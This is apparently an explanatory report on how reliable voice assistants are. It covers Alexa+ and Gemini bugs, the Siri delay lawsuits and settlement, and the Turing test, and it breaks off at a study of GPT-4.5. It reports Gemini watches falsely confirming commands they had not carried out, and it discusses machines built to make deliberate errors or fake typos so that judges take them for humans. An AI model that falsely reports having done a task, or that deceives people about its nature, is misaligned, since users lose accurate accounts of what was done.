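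- It recalled an uploaded recipe with the exact ingredients and measurements, but had no idea what he meant when he asked for it two weeks later. It found the recipe after some prompting.

Alexa+ had the right home address stored, so the Uber error probably occurred when the software filled in the order, the last step Amazon's engineers describe for calling a function. The curtain and the recipe show why the length of a test matters. A reviewer who tried each only once, right after adding it, would have recorded the curtain as a failure and the recipe as a success, but a later try of each gave the opposite result.

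Jennifer Pattison Tuohy, who reviews smart-home products for The Verge, describes asking Alexa+ to make coffee with a connected Bosch machine and being told that it couldn't. In her December 2025 article, which Digitpatrox reposted, she says that Alexa+ had failed to run her coffee routine reliably since she upgraded from the old Alexa, and that it gave a different excuse almost every time.

A fault is harder to fix when the assistant gives a different explanation each time. If a program always gives the same error message, the owner can look it up. A language model can generate a plausible explanation unrelated to the real cause, so three different explanations could come from three faults or from one.

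Tuohy nevertheless named Alexa+ her smart-home software pick of the year. She liked that it adjusted both the lights and the thermostat when she said she wanted a room "dimmer" and "warmer." But she complained that the new assistants were less consistent than the old ones at lights, timers, weather, music and routines. She had noticed this in her own tests and seen many similar reports in online forums. She also writes that Amazon and Google have acknowledged difficulty getting their new assistants to do basic tasks reliably, which is better evidence of a general problem than her tests in one home. Dhruv Jain, the Michigan computer scientist, told her that his research had also found the newer assistants more conversational but less reliable. The article gives no figures for the difference.

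In mobiFlip's *Ich habe Alexa+ getestet und nach einer Woche entnervt wieder abgeschaltet* (2026), published on November 5, German reviewer Martin Thalberg describes a week of early access to Alexa+ on his several Echo devices. Even simple lighting commands seemed to take forever, and Alexa+ mixed up rooms, groups and devices or stopped recognizing them. Once, when he named a lamp and the brightness he wanted, it tried to turn up the heating. He went back to the old Alexa, and writes that he had preferred being told it didn't know how to help to having simple commands misunderstood.

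Thalberg and Wroclawski could both be right about their own homes. They spoke to Alexa in different languages, at least nine months apart, and used different devices. Wroclawski has more than 70 connected devices, and the names people give to devices can make commands easy or hard to tell apart. He had also found the old Alexa increasingly unreliable and had begun moving his smart home away from it a couple of years earlier, while Thalberg's old Alexa had been limited but dependable. An assistant that got the same share of commands right in both houses could therefore seem better than the old Alexa to Wroclawski and worse to Thalberg.

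Amazon has since changed how some appliances connect to Alexa+. In July 2026 it described a toolkit that lets manufacturers specify what their devices can do, so that the assistant can match an ordinary sentence to the right feature. In Amazon's example (2026), a customer says that a child's soccer jersey needs a deep clean but can only go in cold water, and Alexa+ chooses among a washing machine's 30 cycles. Choosing this way leaves more room for error than pressing a button marked "cold wash". Bosch was among the first brands to use the toolkit, and Amazon also mentions a routine that brews coffee when the morning alarm goes off. The toolkit might fix a problem like Tuohy's, but the announcement contains no reliability figures.

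### Gemini on speakers, watches and in cars

Google's assistant has fewer detailed reviews than Alexa+, but a long public record of faults and repairs. After the early-access launch in October 2025, users complained that a command meant for one room could affect devices all over the house. Thurrott's *Google Home Updated with Multiple Gemini Enhancements* reports a fix for this among many changes Google made in response to feedback. Google's release notes describe faster responses to device commands in April 2026, and then a fix for alarms that confused AM with PM. That is a serious error on a very simple request, and the owner may not discover it until the next day.

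McNeal (2026), in *Wear OS users can't get Gemini to control their smart home*, reported on September 4 that dozens of people on Reddit had the same problem with Gemini on their smartwatches. When they asked it to control lights, air conditioners or vacuum cleaners, Gemini said that it had carried out the command, but nothing happened.

The complaints narrowed down the possible causes. The fault affected watches from Google, Samsung and OnePlus, so a defect in one maker's hardware was unlikely. Gemini could still control the same devices from a phone or a speaker, and the Google Home app worked on the watch, so the devices and the watch's connection to them seemed to be fine. That left the link between Gemini on the watch and Google's home-control service. McNeal notes that Google had expanded Gemini's home commands at around the same time, but neither he nor Google established that the update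 was responsible.

By September 18 Google had said it had fixed the watch problem. Horne (2026), in *Gemini's rough patch with smart home controls has spread to Android Auto*, then reported that in some users' cars Gemini was refusing home commands that had worked before. These refusals were less harmful than the watch's false confirmations, after which someone might drive away without knowing that the garage door was still open.

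*Google is working to fix two more frustrating Home bugs* (Keverenge, 2026) described later faults, in which routines failed to run after an alarm and lights with certain non-English names stopped responding to voice commands. In October, *Google Home can once again change smart light colors for you* (Gangwar, 2026) reported that a fault that had stopped people from changing the color of their lights was fixed. *Google is cleaning up Home's messiest bugs* (Schenck, 2026) summarized a much longer list of fixes from later that month.

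| Report | Fault | Where it probably arose |
|---|---|---|
| McNeal, September 4 | Watch confirms a command, but nothing happens | Link between Gemini on the watch and home controls |
| Horne, September 18 | Gemini refuses home commands in cars | Unknown |
| Keverenge, September 24 | Routines don't run after an alarm | Link between the alarm and the routine |
| Keverenge, September 24 | Voice control fails for lights with some non-English names | Recognizing or matching the name |
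| Gangwar, October 7 | Nobody affected can change light colors | Home-control service, not the language model |
| Schenck, October 29 | Confusion between ordinary timers and sleep timers for media | Interpreting the request, or the timer software |
| Schenck, October 29 | Alarm volume set to zero | Alarm software |
| Schenck, October 29 | Speaker says it didn't understand when nobody has spoken to it | Detecting speech meant for the device |

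The last column is inferred from the symptoms because Google has not published the causes. The light-color fault is the clearest example of one that probably did not come from the language model. The app's color selector and automatic routines also failed, and neither needs a language model to interpret a spoken request. Several of the other faults also look like ordinary software bugs. A failure of a language-model assistant is therefore not necessarily a failure of its language model, and a better model might not have prevented it.

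Google often repaired these faults quickly. It fixed the light-color fault within about a day of press reports and promised the fix for non-English names within 24 to 48 hours. The watch fault took up to two weeks to fix. But such quick changes also mean that a review's findings depend on its date. A review would have missed the watch fault in August, before it appeared, or in October, after Google had fixed it.

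A list of fixes is good evidence that the faults existed, because a company has little reason to invent them. It is weaker evidence that the faults are gone, and it doesn't show how many people had them. Several articles about the same list are no stronger evidence than one. *Google rolls out an update that finally tightens the screws on Gemini* (Diaz, 2026) also covered the October update, describing it as help for an assistant that had been struggling. *Google's latest Home update fixes Nest camera headaches and upgrades Gemini* (Bonggolto, 2026) reported another update in November that expanded the voice commands Gemini accepts, which is useful but can also introduce new faults.

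### Complaints without a denominator

An error rate is the number of failures divided by the number of attempts. It can't be calculated from complaints alone, because they cover only some of the failures and don't show how many attempts were made. The number of people who complain about a fault depends on how many use the product, what share of them the fault affects, and what share of those affected post about it. Suppose that a million people use an assistant on a watch. If a fault affects 5% of them, or 50,000 people, and one in a thousand of those posts a complaint, there will be 50 complaints. There will also be 50 if the fault affects only 0.5%, or 5,000 people, and one in a hundred of those complains.

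Changes in complaints over time are also hard to interpret, because how often people use an assistant can change too. Wroclawski began talking to his speakers much more often after he got Alexa+. If someone goes from five commands a day to 20 while the error rate falls from 2% to 1%, they will see six failures a month instead of three, and might reasonably complain more even though the product is twice as reliable.

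An online poll measures the views of the people who vote in it, who may differ from users in general. Horne's article about Android Auto included a poll of readers on their experience with Gemini in the car. Of 598 votes, 5% were for loving it, 12% for calling it mostly good, and 29% for "too chatty and unreliable". The voters had chosen to read an article about Gemini failing in cars and then chosen to vote, so they were not a random sample of drivers. In a random sample of that size, the combined 17% of favorable votes would have a standard error of only about 1.5 points, but that figure does not account for the bias in who voted, which a larger poll of the same kind would also have.

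Complaints are still useful for finding faults and working out what causes them. Dozens of watch owners described the same symptom on different hardware, and some had tried the phone, the speaker and the app for comparison. That is more than most reviewers could have done with one watch. Outsiders are also most likely to learn about rare failures from complaints, because a fault that occurs once in 10,000 requests will almost never appear in a test of ten. But people notice only some failures. Someone who hears "OK, the lights are off" while leaving the house may never learn that the lights stayed on.

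### Counting an assistant's refusals

A company's own records can supply the missing total of utterances received, as they did for the smartwatch study by Schneider and colleagues. The watch refused about 6 to 7% of everything it received. Of the distinct utterances it refused, 70.6% were not meant for it and 24.1% were clear requests that it should have handled. The 24.1% is a share of refused utterances, so it isn't the watch's failure rate on clear requests.

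If 24.1% of all refusals were clear requests that the watch should have handled, multiplying that share by the refusal rate suggests that they made up roughly 1.4 to 1.7% of everything it received. This estimate is probably too high. The researchers began with 7,857 refused inputs and removed replies given mid-conversation, empty transcripts and exact duplicates, so a sentence that the watch refused 20 times counted once. When they used a classifier to sort all 7,857, the overall pattern was similar but the share of unintended input was larger.

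The calculation also leaves out every request that the watch confidently matched to the wrong intent. Schneider and colleagues regard such mistakes as more serious than unnecessary refusals, because after a refusal the user only has to try again. A study like this would have left out Thalberg's lamp and the false confirmations on Gemini's watches.

Most of the clear requests that the watch refused were open-ended, such as general-knowledge questions, news searches and requests for a story or joke. Fewer were fixed tasks, such as setting a timer or measuring a pulse. This is consistent with the older design being good at constrained queries and poor at everything else. But people may also have asked for fixed tasks less often, and the study doesn't give the number of successful requests of each type, so its data can't show whether the watch handled open-ended requests worse.

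The labels are also somewhat uncertain. Four German-speaking researchers judged from a transcript what each person had wanted, without hearing the rest of the conversation or asking the person. On a shared sample of 350 utterances, three of them reached a kappa of 0.76, which is good agreement but leaves a fair number of disputed cases.

These percentages cannot be applied directly to Alexa+ or Gemini for Home. The watch used the older design, and most of its users were between 60 and 90. It also had no wake word, so it listened when the wearer touched the screen or after it asked a question, such as a reminder to drink water. A speaker with a wake word would pick up other sounds in different circumstances, though Google's October repair for speakers that apologized to an empty room suggests that speakers have the problem too.

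Amazon, Google and Apple could publish the same kind of count for their own assistants, with the number of requests of each type and the share that failed. Refusals would be easy to count automatically. Wrong actions would be harder to count because the software doesn't detect its own mistakes, but some could be found by looking for users who immediately reverse a command or repeat it in different words. That count would need checking by hand, since people also change their minds.

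## What Apple advertised, what it shipped and what it paid

In March 2025 a news report on a private Apple meeting gave a rough success rate from the company's own tests of some unreleased Siri features. Apple had advertised those features for about six months, and later agreed to pay $250 million to settle a lawsuit over them. Court papers and press reports document the case in unusual detail.

### The promise and the delays

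On June 10, 2024, Apple (2024) announced Apple Intelligence, its name for a set of AI functions on its phones, tablets and computers. It included three major additions to Siri:

- Siri would understand what was on the screen. If a friend texted a new address, the user could say "Add this address to his contact card".
- It would take hundreds of new actions in apps, such as sending Saturday's barbecue photos to a friend.
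- It would use personal information on the device. Asked when Mom's flight was landing, it would find the flight and check live tracking.

Most of Apple's examples were constrained queries. There is one right address to save and one right flight to look up.

The announcement was unclear about timing. Apple wrote in the main text that Siri "will be able to" take the new actions, but in a picture caption that it "can now" take them. In a closing note, Apple promised a beta that fall, with some unnamed features to follow over the next year. People who followed Apple closely soon had a better idea of the timing. *Delayed Siri Features Settlement* (Tsai, 2026) links to a July 2024 blog post headed "Apple Intelligence for Siri in Spring 2025".

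Apple nevertheless used the new Siri to sell the iPhone 16, which it launched in September 2024. One commercial, "More Personal Siri", starred the actor Bella Ramsey. The National Advertising Division, an American industry body that reviews advertisements, later found that Apple's phrase "available now" implied that the phones came with the updated Siri, which they did not.

The Edge Malaysia's *Apple's Siri chief calls AI delays ugly and embarrassing, promises fixes* (2025), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, says that when Apple showed the features in June 2024, it used a video mock-up and had only a barely working prototype. The company planned to release them in April 2025, then moved the date to May. On March 7, 2025, it announced an indefinite delay, and it also withdrew the advertisements.

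Bloomberg later indicated that an update would come in February 2026, according to Wccftech's *Apple Pays Quarter Of A Billion Dollars For Overpromising And Underdelivering*, but news of another delay came that month. Apple presented Siri AI in June 2026, again promoting personal context and onscreen awareness. The public release in September came 27 months after the first announcement and about two years after the launch of the iPhone 16. By then, Siri AI could do at least some of what Apple had promised. Bhutani used it to find a restaurant tip in a text message, a task that closely resembles Apple's 2024 example of finding a podcast that a friend had recommended.

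### How often the features worked in early 2025

Many accounts of the delay repeat a claim from the same Bloomberg report that the features worked two-thirds to 80% of the time. Robby Walker, the senior director who oversaw Siri, gave that figure to his staff at a private meeting, and people who knew what he had said told Bloomberg. Apple declined to comment, and the public has no test results to check the figure against.

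Bloomberg applied the figure to the delayed technology in general, while BGR's *Apple's Top Siri Exec Calls AI Crisis 'Ugly' And 'Embarrassing'* applied it only to onscreen awareness. Bloomberg's report doesn't describe the requests that Apple's engineers tried, how often they repeated each one, or what counted as working properly. The figure is probably an average success rate on a single try, or pass@1. The range might reflect differences between features, or it might just be a rough estimate.

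At these rates, someone who makes three such requests a day would see 18 to 30 failures a month. If each request succeeds or fails independently, all three succeed on 51% of days at the higher rate and 30% at the lower one. Siri's 83% on Loup's 2019 questions was only slightly better than the higher rate, but mistakes by the new features could do more damage than a failed web search, which wastes a few seconds. For example, Siri could send photos to the wrong person.

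Walker told his staff that quality was the reason for the delay. He wanted to raise the percentages until users had "something they can really count on", and said competitors might have released features in the same state or worse. Bloomberg reported that Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, had told other executives that the features weren't working as advertised, and that his concerns prompted the delay. Walker also warned that other projects might now be more urgent, so even the following year's target was uncertain.

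At the same meeting, Walker showed the features working. Siri found his driver's license number and photos of a particular child, put content into an email and added recipients. If each of four requests has an 80% chance of success, all four will work 41% of the time, and a presenter can improve those odds by choosing requests that usually work. A smooth demonstration, whether to Apple's staff or in a commercial, is therefore weak evidence of reliability.

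### Landsheft v. Apple

Peter Landsheft sued Apple in federal court in California on March 19, 2025, twelve days after the company announced the delay. The court combined his case with seven similar ones. The plaintiffs accused Apple of false advertising, unfair competition, fraud and breach of contract and warranty. They argued that Apple had presented Siri features as working when they did not yet exist, and that buyers had overpaid for their phones as a result.

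Apple answered that it had said from the start that features would arrive over time. It had already delivered more than 20 other Apple Intelligence features, and it argued that people buy new iPhones for many reasons unrelated to Siri. In September 2025 Apple asked the court to dismiss the case. The two sides agreed on the outline of a settlement in December, before the judge ruled.

*Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (Clarkson, Danitz and King, 2026) explains how the plaintiffs' lawyers estimated the overpayment. Their survey expert, Steven Gaskin, used conjoint analysis, which estimates how much each feature is worth to people from their choices between products with different features and prices. He concluded that changing "Basic Siri" to "an AI Enhanced Siri" added 5.5% to the price of an iPhone. At an average price of about $1,110, that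 is $61.06 per phone, or $2.26 billion for the 37 million phones in the case. The settlement is about 11% of that.

Gaskin's comparison estimates the difference in price between having the feature and not having it. It doesn't estimate how much less people would pay if the feature arrived two years late or failed one time in five. Apple argued that delivering the features would eliminate the damages, and the plaintiffs' lawyers acknowledged that they might recover nothing at trial.

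### What buyers can claim

The two sides signed the *Class Action Settlement Agreement and Release* (2026) on May 5, 2026. It covers U.S. residents who bought an iPhone 15 Pro, an iPhone 15 Pro Max or any iPhone 16 model in the United States between June 10, 2024, and March 29, 2025, and not for resale. Claimants must confirm that they expected a Siri Apple Intelligence feature when they bought the phone and did not receive it. Claims are due by December 21, 2026.

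The standard payment is $25 per phone, but it can fall below that or rise to as much as $95, depending on the number of claims. In May the lawyers said they would ask for up to $70 million in fees. If the court grants the full amount and other costs match their estimates, about $174 million will be left for buyers.

| Phones claimed | Share of the 37 million | Payment per phone |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 100% | about $4.70 |
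| 7.0 million | 19% | $25 |
| 2.8 million | 8% | $61 |
| 1.8 million or fewer | 5% or less | $95 |

In November the lawyers told the court that claimants would probably receive at least $61.06 per phone, according to *What is the Apple Siri settlement?* (Lake, 2026). Given the figures above, this means they expected claims for at most about one phone in thirteen. The fund covers only 11% of the estimated total overpayment, but because most buyers will get nothing, those who file could recover everything the plaintiffs' experts say they overpaid.

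As of December 7, 2026, the court had not given final approval, and nobody will be paid before the final hearing. Judge Noël Wise gave preliminary approval on July 17, which allowed the administrator to notify buyers. Five of the named plaintiffs had objected that the settlement treated buyers with very different claims alike. Wise disagreed, writing in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) that the Siri features had the same underlying value on every eligible phone. The order scheduled the final hearing for September 2027, but in August she moved it to February 24, 2027, according to MacRumors' *Siri AI Settlement* (2026).

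Apple did not admit fault, and Wise did not decide whether the plaintiffs were right. The company told Reuters that it had settled claims about "the availability of two additional features". Both sides accept that the features were missing when the phones went on sale, but they disagreed about whether the advertisements had misled buyers. The settlement does not cover two suits that Apple's shareholders brought over the delays.

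### The suit over the first Siri advertisements

Buyers had filed a similar lawsuit against Apple in 2012 over the original Siri, which it introduced with the iPhone 4S in 2011. In the commercials, people asked Siri to text friends about a band's performance or show them how to play a chord, and it did so promptly. The buyers said Siri could not do such things consistently.

*Siri, does this complaint state a claim?* (Tushnet, 2013) describes some of Siri's failures. One plaintiff asked "how do you play an A chord?" and Siri offered to search the web for "how do you plan a quart?" A Huffington Post blogger repeated all seven requests from one commercial word for word, and only two worked on the first try, one of them after a very long wait. Seven requests in one person's voice give only a rough estimate of the success rate (95% confidence interval about 8% to 64%), but even 64% is well below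 what most people would expect after watching the commercial.

Judge Claudia Wilken dismissed the case in July 2013 but let the plaintiffs revise their complaint. They had not made clear whether they meant that Siri never answered, was always wrong, was slower than in the commercials or less consistent. She told them to estimate how often they had expected Siri to succeed, and Courthouse News reports that they never did. In February 2014 she dismissed the case for good. She also reasoned that consumers know commercials are unlikely to show failed attempts.

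The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal by two votes to one in *In re: iPhone 4S Consumer Litigation* (2016). The majority held that the plaintiffs had not specified how consistently they expected Siri to work or how often it did. The court refused to rehear the case that May. The suit ended before trial, so the outcome does not establish that the commercials were accurate.

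The dissenting judge, Barry Silverman, thought the majority had misread the complaint. In his view, the plaintiffs had described specific functions in the commercials and alleged that Siri did not perform them. He pointed out that refrigerator commercials don't promise that food will stay cold "consistently" either, because buyers take that for granted.

The majority had a point, since a list of failures doesn't give a failure rate. But the plaintiffs could easily have estimated Siri's success rate to within ten percentage points with about 100 tries of the advertised requests. The rate that the commercials led people to expect is harder to establish, though a consumer survey could have estimated it. Silverman answered that the plaintiffs didn't need such evidence yet, because the court was deciding only whether their complaint was detailed enough to proceed.

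### Missing features and unreliable ones

The two lawsuits concerned different kinds of overstatement. The law firm Loeb & Loeb's *When AI Marketing Gets Ahead of AI Engineering* (2026) describes the claim in *Landsheft* as one of paying extra for AI features that Apple had marketed as ready when they weren't. Anyone with an iPhone 16 could quickly confirm that the features were missing. The 2012 suit was about a feature that existed but often failed, so the plaintiffs had to say how often it failed and how often a reasonable buyer would have expected it to fail.

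In the later case, the feature was missing because it was unreliable. If Apple had released it in spring 2025 working two-thirds to 80% of the time, buyers would probably have had a complaint much like the 2012 one. Walker's figure could have helped them show how often Siri worked, but they would still have needed to show what the advertisements led people to expect.

These two cases suggest that a company may face more legal risk for withholding an unreliable feature it has advertised than for releasing it. This conclusion is tentative because it rests on only two cases, the 2016 decision is not binding precedent, and no court ruled on the merits of *Landsheft*. Apple could have avoided both risks by finishing the features before advertising them. Walker complained to his staff that Apple had not waited to show people its plan until "after it's done".

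## What the Turing test measures and what it leaves out

The lawsuits over Siri were about whether it did what people asked. A machine can pass a Turing test without doing what people ask, because the judge decides only whether it seems human. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing even had his imaginary machine give a wrong answer to a sum.

### The imitation game

Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss, so he replaced it with a game for three people. An interrogator in a separate room exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's place, and Turing asks whether the interrogator will decide wrongly as often as before.

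Scholars disagree about whether Turing wanted the machine to imitate a woman or just a person. In his introduction to a reprint of Turing's paper, the philosopher Jack Copeland thinks a person is more likely. Researchers usually run the test that way.

Under this rule, the pass mark depends on how well people do in the same game. If interrogators choose wrongly in 40 of 100 games between a man and a woman, a machine passes if they choose wrongly in 40 of 100 games against it.

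Turing's best-known figure comes from his forecast that in about fifty years a computer could play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. Such a machine would fool the judge in at least 30% of games, whereas a judge who guessed would be wrong in half. Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues (2025) complain in *The Imitation Game According To Turing* that others have treated this forecast as the pass mark. *Who are you?* (2026) also distinguishes the forecast from a pass mark.

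Neither the rule nor the forecast depends on how many answers are correct. The game also leaves out much of what a voice assistant does. The players type, so it doesn't test whether a machine recognizes a spoken request correctly. Turing let the players boast about their abilities but wrote that the interrogator "cannot demand practical demonstrations". A machine could therefore falsely claim to have turned off the kitchen light, and the judge could not check. In 2026, Gemini gave some watch owners false confirmations of this kind.

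### A wrong sum

In Turing's sample conversation, the interrogator asks for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge in Scotland. The machine declines because it "never could write poetry". Asked to add 34957 and 70764, it pauses for about 30 seconds and answers 105621. It then takes 15 seconds to solve a simple chess problem correctly.

The correct sum is 105721. Turing doesn't comment on the error, but a person could easily make it. In the hundreds column, 9 and 7 make 16, and the 1 carried from the tens makes 17. Anyone who forgets the carried 1 writes a 6 instead of a 7 and gets 105621.

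By the measures used for voice assistants, the machine attempted two of its three tasks and got one right. An assistant with that record would be nearly useless, but a judge might find the same replies convincingly human.

Later in the paper, Turing considers the objection that an interrogator could expose the machine with arithmetic problems "because of its deadly accuracy". He replies that a machine programmed for the game would deliberately make mistakes chosen to confuse the interrogator. *Learning to Play* (2026) applies the same reasoning to chess, where a machine could give itself away by playing much better than a person.

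An answer helps the judge only if people and machines give it at different rates. If people get such a sum wrong one time in ten, and the judge expects a machine to do so one time in a thousand, a wrong total is 100 times as likely to come from a person. A right total tells the judge very little, because either is almost equally likely to give it. An occasional wrong answer therefore helps a machine in the game, although it would hurt someone who needed the total.

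The type of mistake also matters. Turing expected a mechanical fault to make the machine choose an unsuitable kind of error. If the machine were asked to add 34957 and 70764, a judge might accept 105621 as a slip, but probably not 12.

Modern experimenters have given machines similar instructions. Temtsin and colleagues told the language model in their test to delay its answers and to frequently "make human-style grammatical errors", both of which would be defects in an assistant.

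Gonçalves (2025), in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, argues that Turing did not want trickery. On his reading, a machine's mistakes should arise naturally from learning, and a machine built specifically to pass the test doesn't qualify. Turing did write that learned processes never produce completely certain results, and in a 1951 lecture he called one way of rigging a machine's education "a gross form of cheating". But his passage on arithmetic describes a machine programmed to make mistakes deliberately, and Turing told readers to reconcile the two passages themselves. Under either reading, a wrong answer counts against the machine only if it makes the judge suspicious.

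### What a short chat can expose

A judge could try to catch an unreliable machine by asking it for facts. Suppose the machine has a 5% chance of getting each question wrong, independently of the others, and the judge asks eight in a five-minute chat. The chance of at least one wrong answer is 1 − 0.95^8, or 34%, so the judge would see no error in about two chats out of three.

An error exposes the machine only if the judge notices it and thinks a person wouldn't have made it. If one error in four does so, each question has a 1.25% chance of exposing the machine, and eight questions together have a 10% chance. The table lists such errors as "telling errors" and also includes a longer chat with 24 questions.

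| Factual answers that are wrong | Any error in 8 questions | A telling error in 8 | Any error in 24 questions | A telling error in 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 2% | 21% | 6% |
| 5% | 34% | 10% | 71% | 26% |
| 20% | 83% | 34% | over 99% | 71% |

The one-in-four share is an illustration, and the real share depends on the questions. Few people could name every Super Bowl winner, so wrong answers like those Siri gave in 2025 wouldn't necessarily give a machine away, and a perfect list might look more suspicious. But if the machine named the Philadelphia Eagles for game after game, a judge might well suspect a fault, because a pattern of errors can reveal more than a single error.

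Eight correct answers would also be too few to show that a machine was reliable. Judges spend part of a chat on small talk and opinions, which have no right answers. They also have little reason to ask the same question ten times, so the test gives almost no information about consistency.

### A machine that only looks things up

The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), argued that even a perfect conversation would not prove a machine intelligent. He imagined a machine that works as follows:

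1. Programmers list every series of sentences that someone could type in an hour. The list is enormous but finite, because English has a finite number of words.
2. They keep only the conversations in which one side's replies are all sensible. To make the replies convincing, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.
3. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line.
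4. After the judge's next message, it finds the conversations that begin with all three lines so far, and continues in the same way.

The machine could converse sensibly for an hour, but Block concluded that it had "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers had done all the thinking.

Nobody could build Block's machine, because it would have to store too many conversations. Block considered an estimate of 10^15 meaningful 20-word sentences, with about 100 sentences in an hour's test. That gives (10^15)^100, or 10^1500, possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replied to this objection that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he was disputing a claim about what intelligence is.

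Copeland answers that Turing made no such claim. Turing called the game a criterion for thinking, not a definition, so in Copeland's view it only has to work in the actual world, where the table can't exist. Turing also accepted that a machine might think but fail the game because it thinks very differently from a person. *Behaviorism and psychologism* also disputes Block's reasoning, arguing that the machine's use of language, not its inner workings, shows that it lacks intelligence.

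This dispute matters less for reliability. A system's intelligence may depend on how it works inside, but its reliability depends only on what it does. A table with one row for each Super Bowl would have answered those questions more accurately than Siri did, without being intelligent. Block's conversation machine could have any error rate its programmers chose, because its replies have to be sensible but not necessarily true, and the Aunt Bertha it imitates may know nothing about football.

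Block also made a simpler criticism, that people are too easily fooled. His example was ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum described in 1966. It imitated a psychiatrist by searching for keywords. If someone mentioned their father, it might ask what else came to mind when they thought of him. If it found no keyword, it could return to an earlier remark or use a stock phrase. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it privately. A program like this makes no factual errors because its attempt rate on factual questions is zero.

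### Imitation as the wrong goal

In their 1995 paper *Turing Test Considered Harmful*, the AI researchers Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford argued that their field should stop trying to pass the test, because the world already has plenty of people and computer programs are often useful because they are unlike them. A program that does one job superbly and nothing else would fail the test, but Hayes and Ford looked forward to owning several such programs, for jobs such as mowing the lawn and preparing taxes.

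They compared hiding a machine's inhuman abilities to gluing a beak and feathers onto an airplane. Early inventors had good reason to copy birds, which were their only example of flight. But engineers made progress when they pursued separate goals, such as lift and control, by any means that worked. The resulting airplanes are useful to passengers even though none would pass for a bird.

Hayes and Ford also thought the test rewarded the wrong skills and would produce "an artificial con artist". They cited the Loebner competition, an annual chatbot contest, where one winning program sometimes mistyped a word on purpose, then backspaced and corrected it at human speed, a trick that would not help a user. Some judges mistook a woman for a machine because she wrote long, informative paragraphs, which a user might welcome.

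Their complaint that the test can't measure partial success is weaker, because the share of judges a machine fools can rise, say from 10% to 40%, and Turing stated his own forecast as a percentage. But a higher share doesn't show whether the machine has learned more facts or become better at faking typing errors.

French (2012) wrote in *Moving Beyond the Turing Test* that computers should interact with people rather than imitate them. Rohit Prasad, then Alexa's head scientist, criticized the test as a goal for voice assistants.

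Conversational skill is still useful in an assistant. Alexa+ could handle a five-year-old's pauses and repeated words, which the old Alexa often could not. But the boy benefited because the software interpreted his speech correctly, and he would have benefited just as much if he knew it was a machine.

### Harder questions and Turing's purpose

Defenders of the test point out that the judge may ask anything. Turing compared the game to an oral examination, which can reveal whether someone understands a subject or has learned it by rote. In his example, the interrogator asks whether "a spring day" would do as well in the line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day". The witness replies that it wouldn't scan. The interrogator then suggests "a winter's day", which does scan, and the witness objects that nobody wants to be compared to one.

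In a Turing test, the judge can base each follow-up on the last answer, which makes bluffing harder. A skilled judge might therefore learn things about a machine's understanding that a list of separate questions, such as Loup's 800, would miss. But the score still depends on seeming human, so a quick, exact answer to a sum may count against the machine.

Longer or more expert questioning should also make the test harder to pass. French (2000) argued in *Peeking behind the screen* that no computer could pass a rigorous test without having experienced the world as people do. He proposed questions that probe the associations people build up over a lifetime. Such questions may be good at exposing machines, but they test for typical human responses rather than correct ones. A machine that passed would have shown that it was more humanlike, but not that it could reliably set an alarm.

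The evidence is mixed on whether longer conversations help judges identify the machine. Almost every judge identified it when Temtsin and colleagues set no time limit, but the length of a game did not predict whether the judge was right. According to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, later models passed as human in conversations of up to 15 minutes.

Expert judges would also change the game Turing described. He wanted average interrogators and said in 1952 that they should not be experts on machines. Gonçalves suggests that Turing thought experts would be biased against machines because people are less inclined to see intelligence in something they can explain.

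Finally, Turing did not design a product test. He wrote that he was asking whether "imaginable computers" could do well in his game, not whether the computers of 1950 could. Gonçalves reads the test as a thought experiment and blames later chatbot contests for turning it into a practical benchmark. That reading is only partly right, since Turing also wrote of waiting until the end of the century and then "doing the experiment". But it defends Turing well against the charge that he set a poor standard for useful software. It also means that a company can't cite his paper to justify treating a pass as evidence that its assistant is accurate.

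### Seeming human and being reliable

Seeming human and being reliable are separate properties, and each can occur without the other.

| | Reliable at the task | Unreliable at the task |
|---|---|---|
| **Seems human** | A careful librarian who answers by text message and looks up every fact | A machine like Turing's that gets sums wrong in a human way |
| **Does not seem human** | A pocket calculator doing addition | Siri in January 2025, naming Super Bowl winners |

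Seeming human doesn't guarantee correct answers, because people make mistakes too. Those who took Humanity's First Exam with pen and paper got about 9% of its easy original questions wrong.

The two properties can still be related in practice. A better language model might improve both, but other changes might improve one and damage the other. In EVA-Bench, the most accurate system almost never passed on conversational experience, although the benchmark didn't test whether callers thought the system was human.

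The errors of Siri and Alexa show that a company can sell a product as a conversational helper while it fails at simple requests. They don't show that a machine can pass a Turing test and still be unreliable, because the older Siri and Alexa had not passed one. They also don't show that a machine that fails the test will be unreliable, since a calculator is reliable and would fail it too.

An unreliable machine could pass under Turing's rules, because a judge may accept wrong answers as human. To find out whether any real machine has done so, and how often it would be wrong, researchers would have to give one system both a Turing test and a set of constrained queries, and repeat the queries to measure its consistency.

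The instructions would also have to stay the same. According to *Who are you?*, success in recent Turing tests depends strongly on the persona prompt, which tells a model to play a particular human character. If the character is a student who is bad at math, the model may get sums wrong that it would otherwise get right. Its accuracy without the prompt would then be a poor guide to the accuracy of the system that passed.

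## Controlled Turing tests in text and in speech

In the best-known Turing test of a language model, the result depended on a persona prompt. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of games when it was told to play a shy young person who used slang, and in 36% without those instructions. In a separate test of recorded speech, none of the nine systems passed.

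### How the text test worked

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen released their results in March 2025 and published them in a scientific journal in May 2026. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at UC San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They recruited another 205 people from Prolific for a later experiment with longer chats.

In each game, a judge exchanged typed messages with a person and a machine at the same time, on a split screen, and had up to five minutes to identify the person. Half the games lasted less than 4.2 minutes, and a typical conversation contained eight messages. The software delayed the machine's replies according to the length of the messages, so that instant answers wouldn't reveal which one it was. Each participant played eight games, four as the judge and four as the person the judge had to identify.

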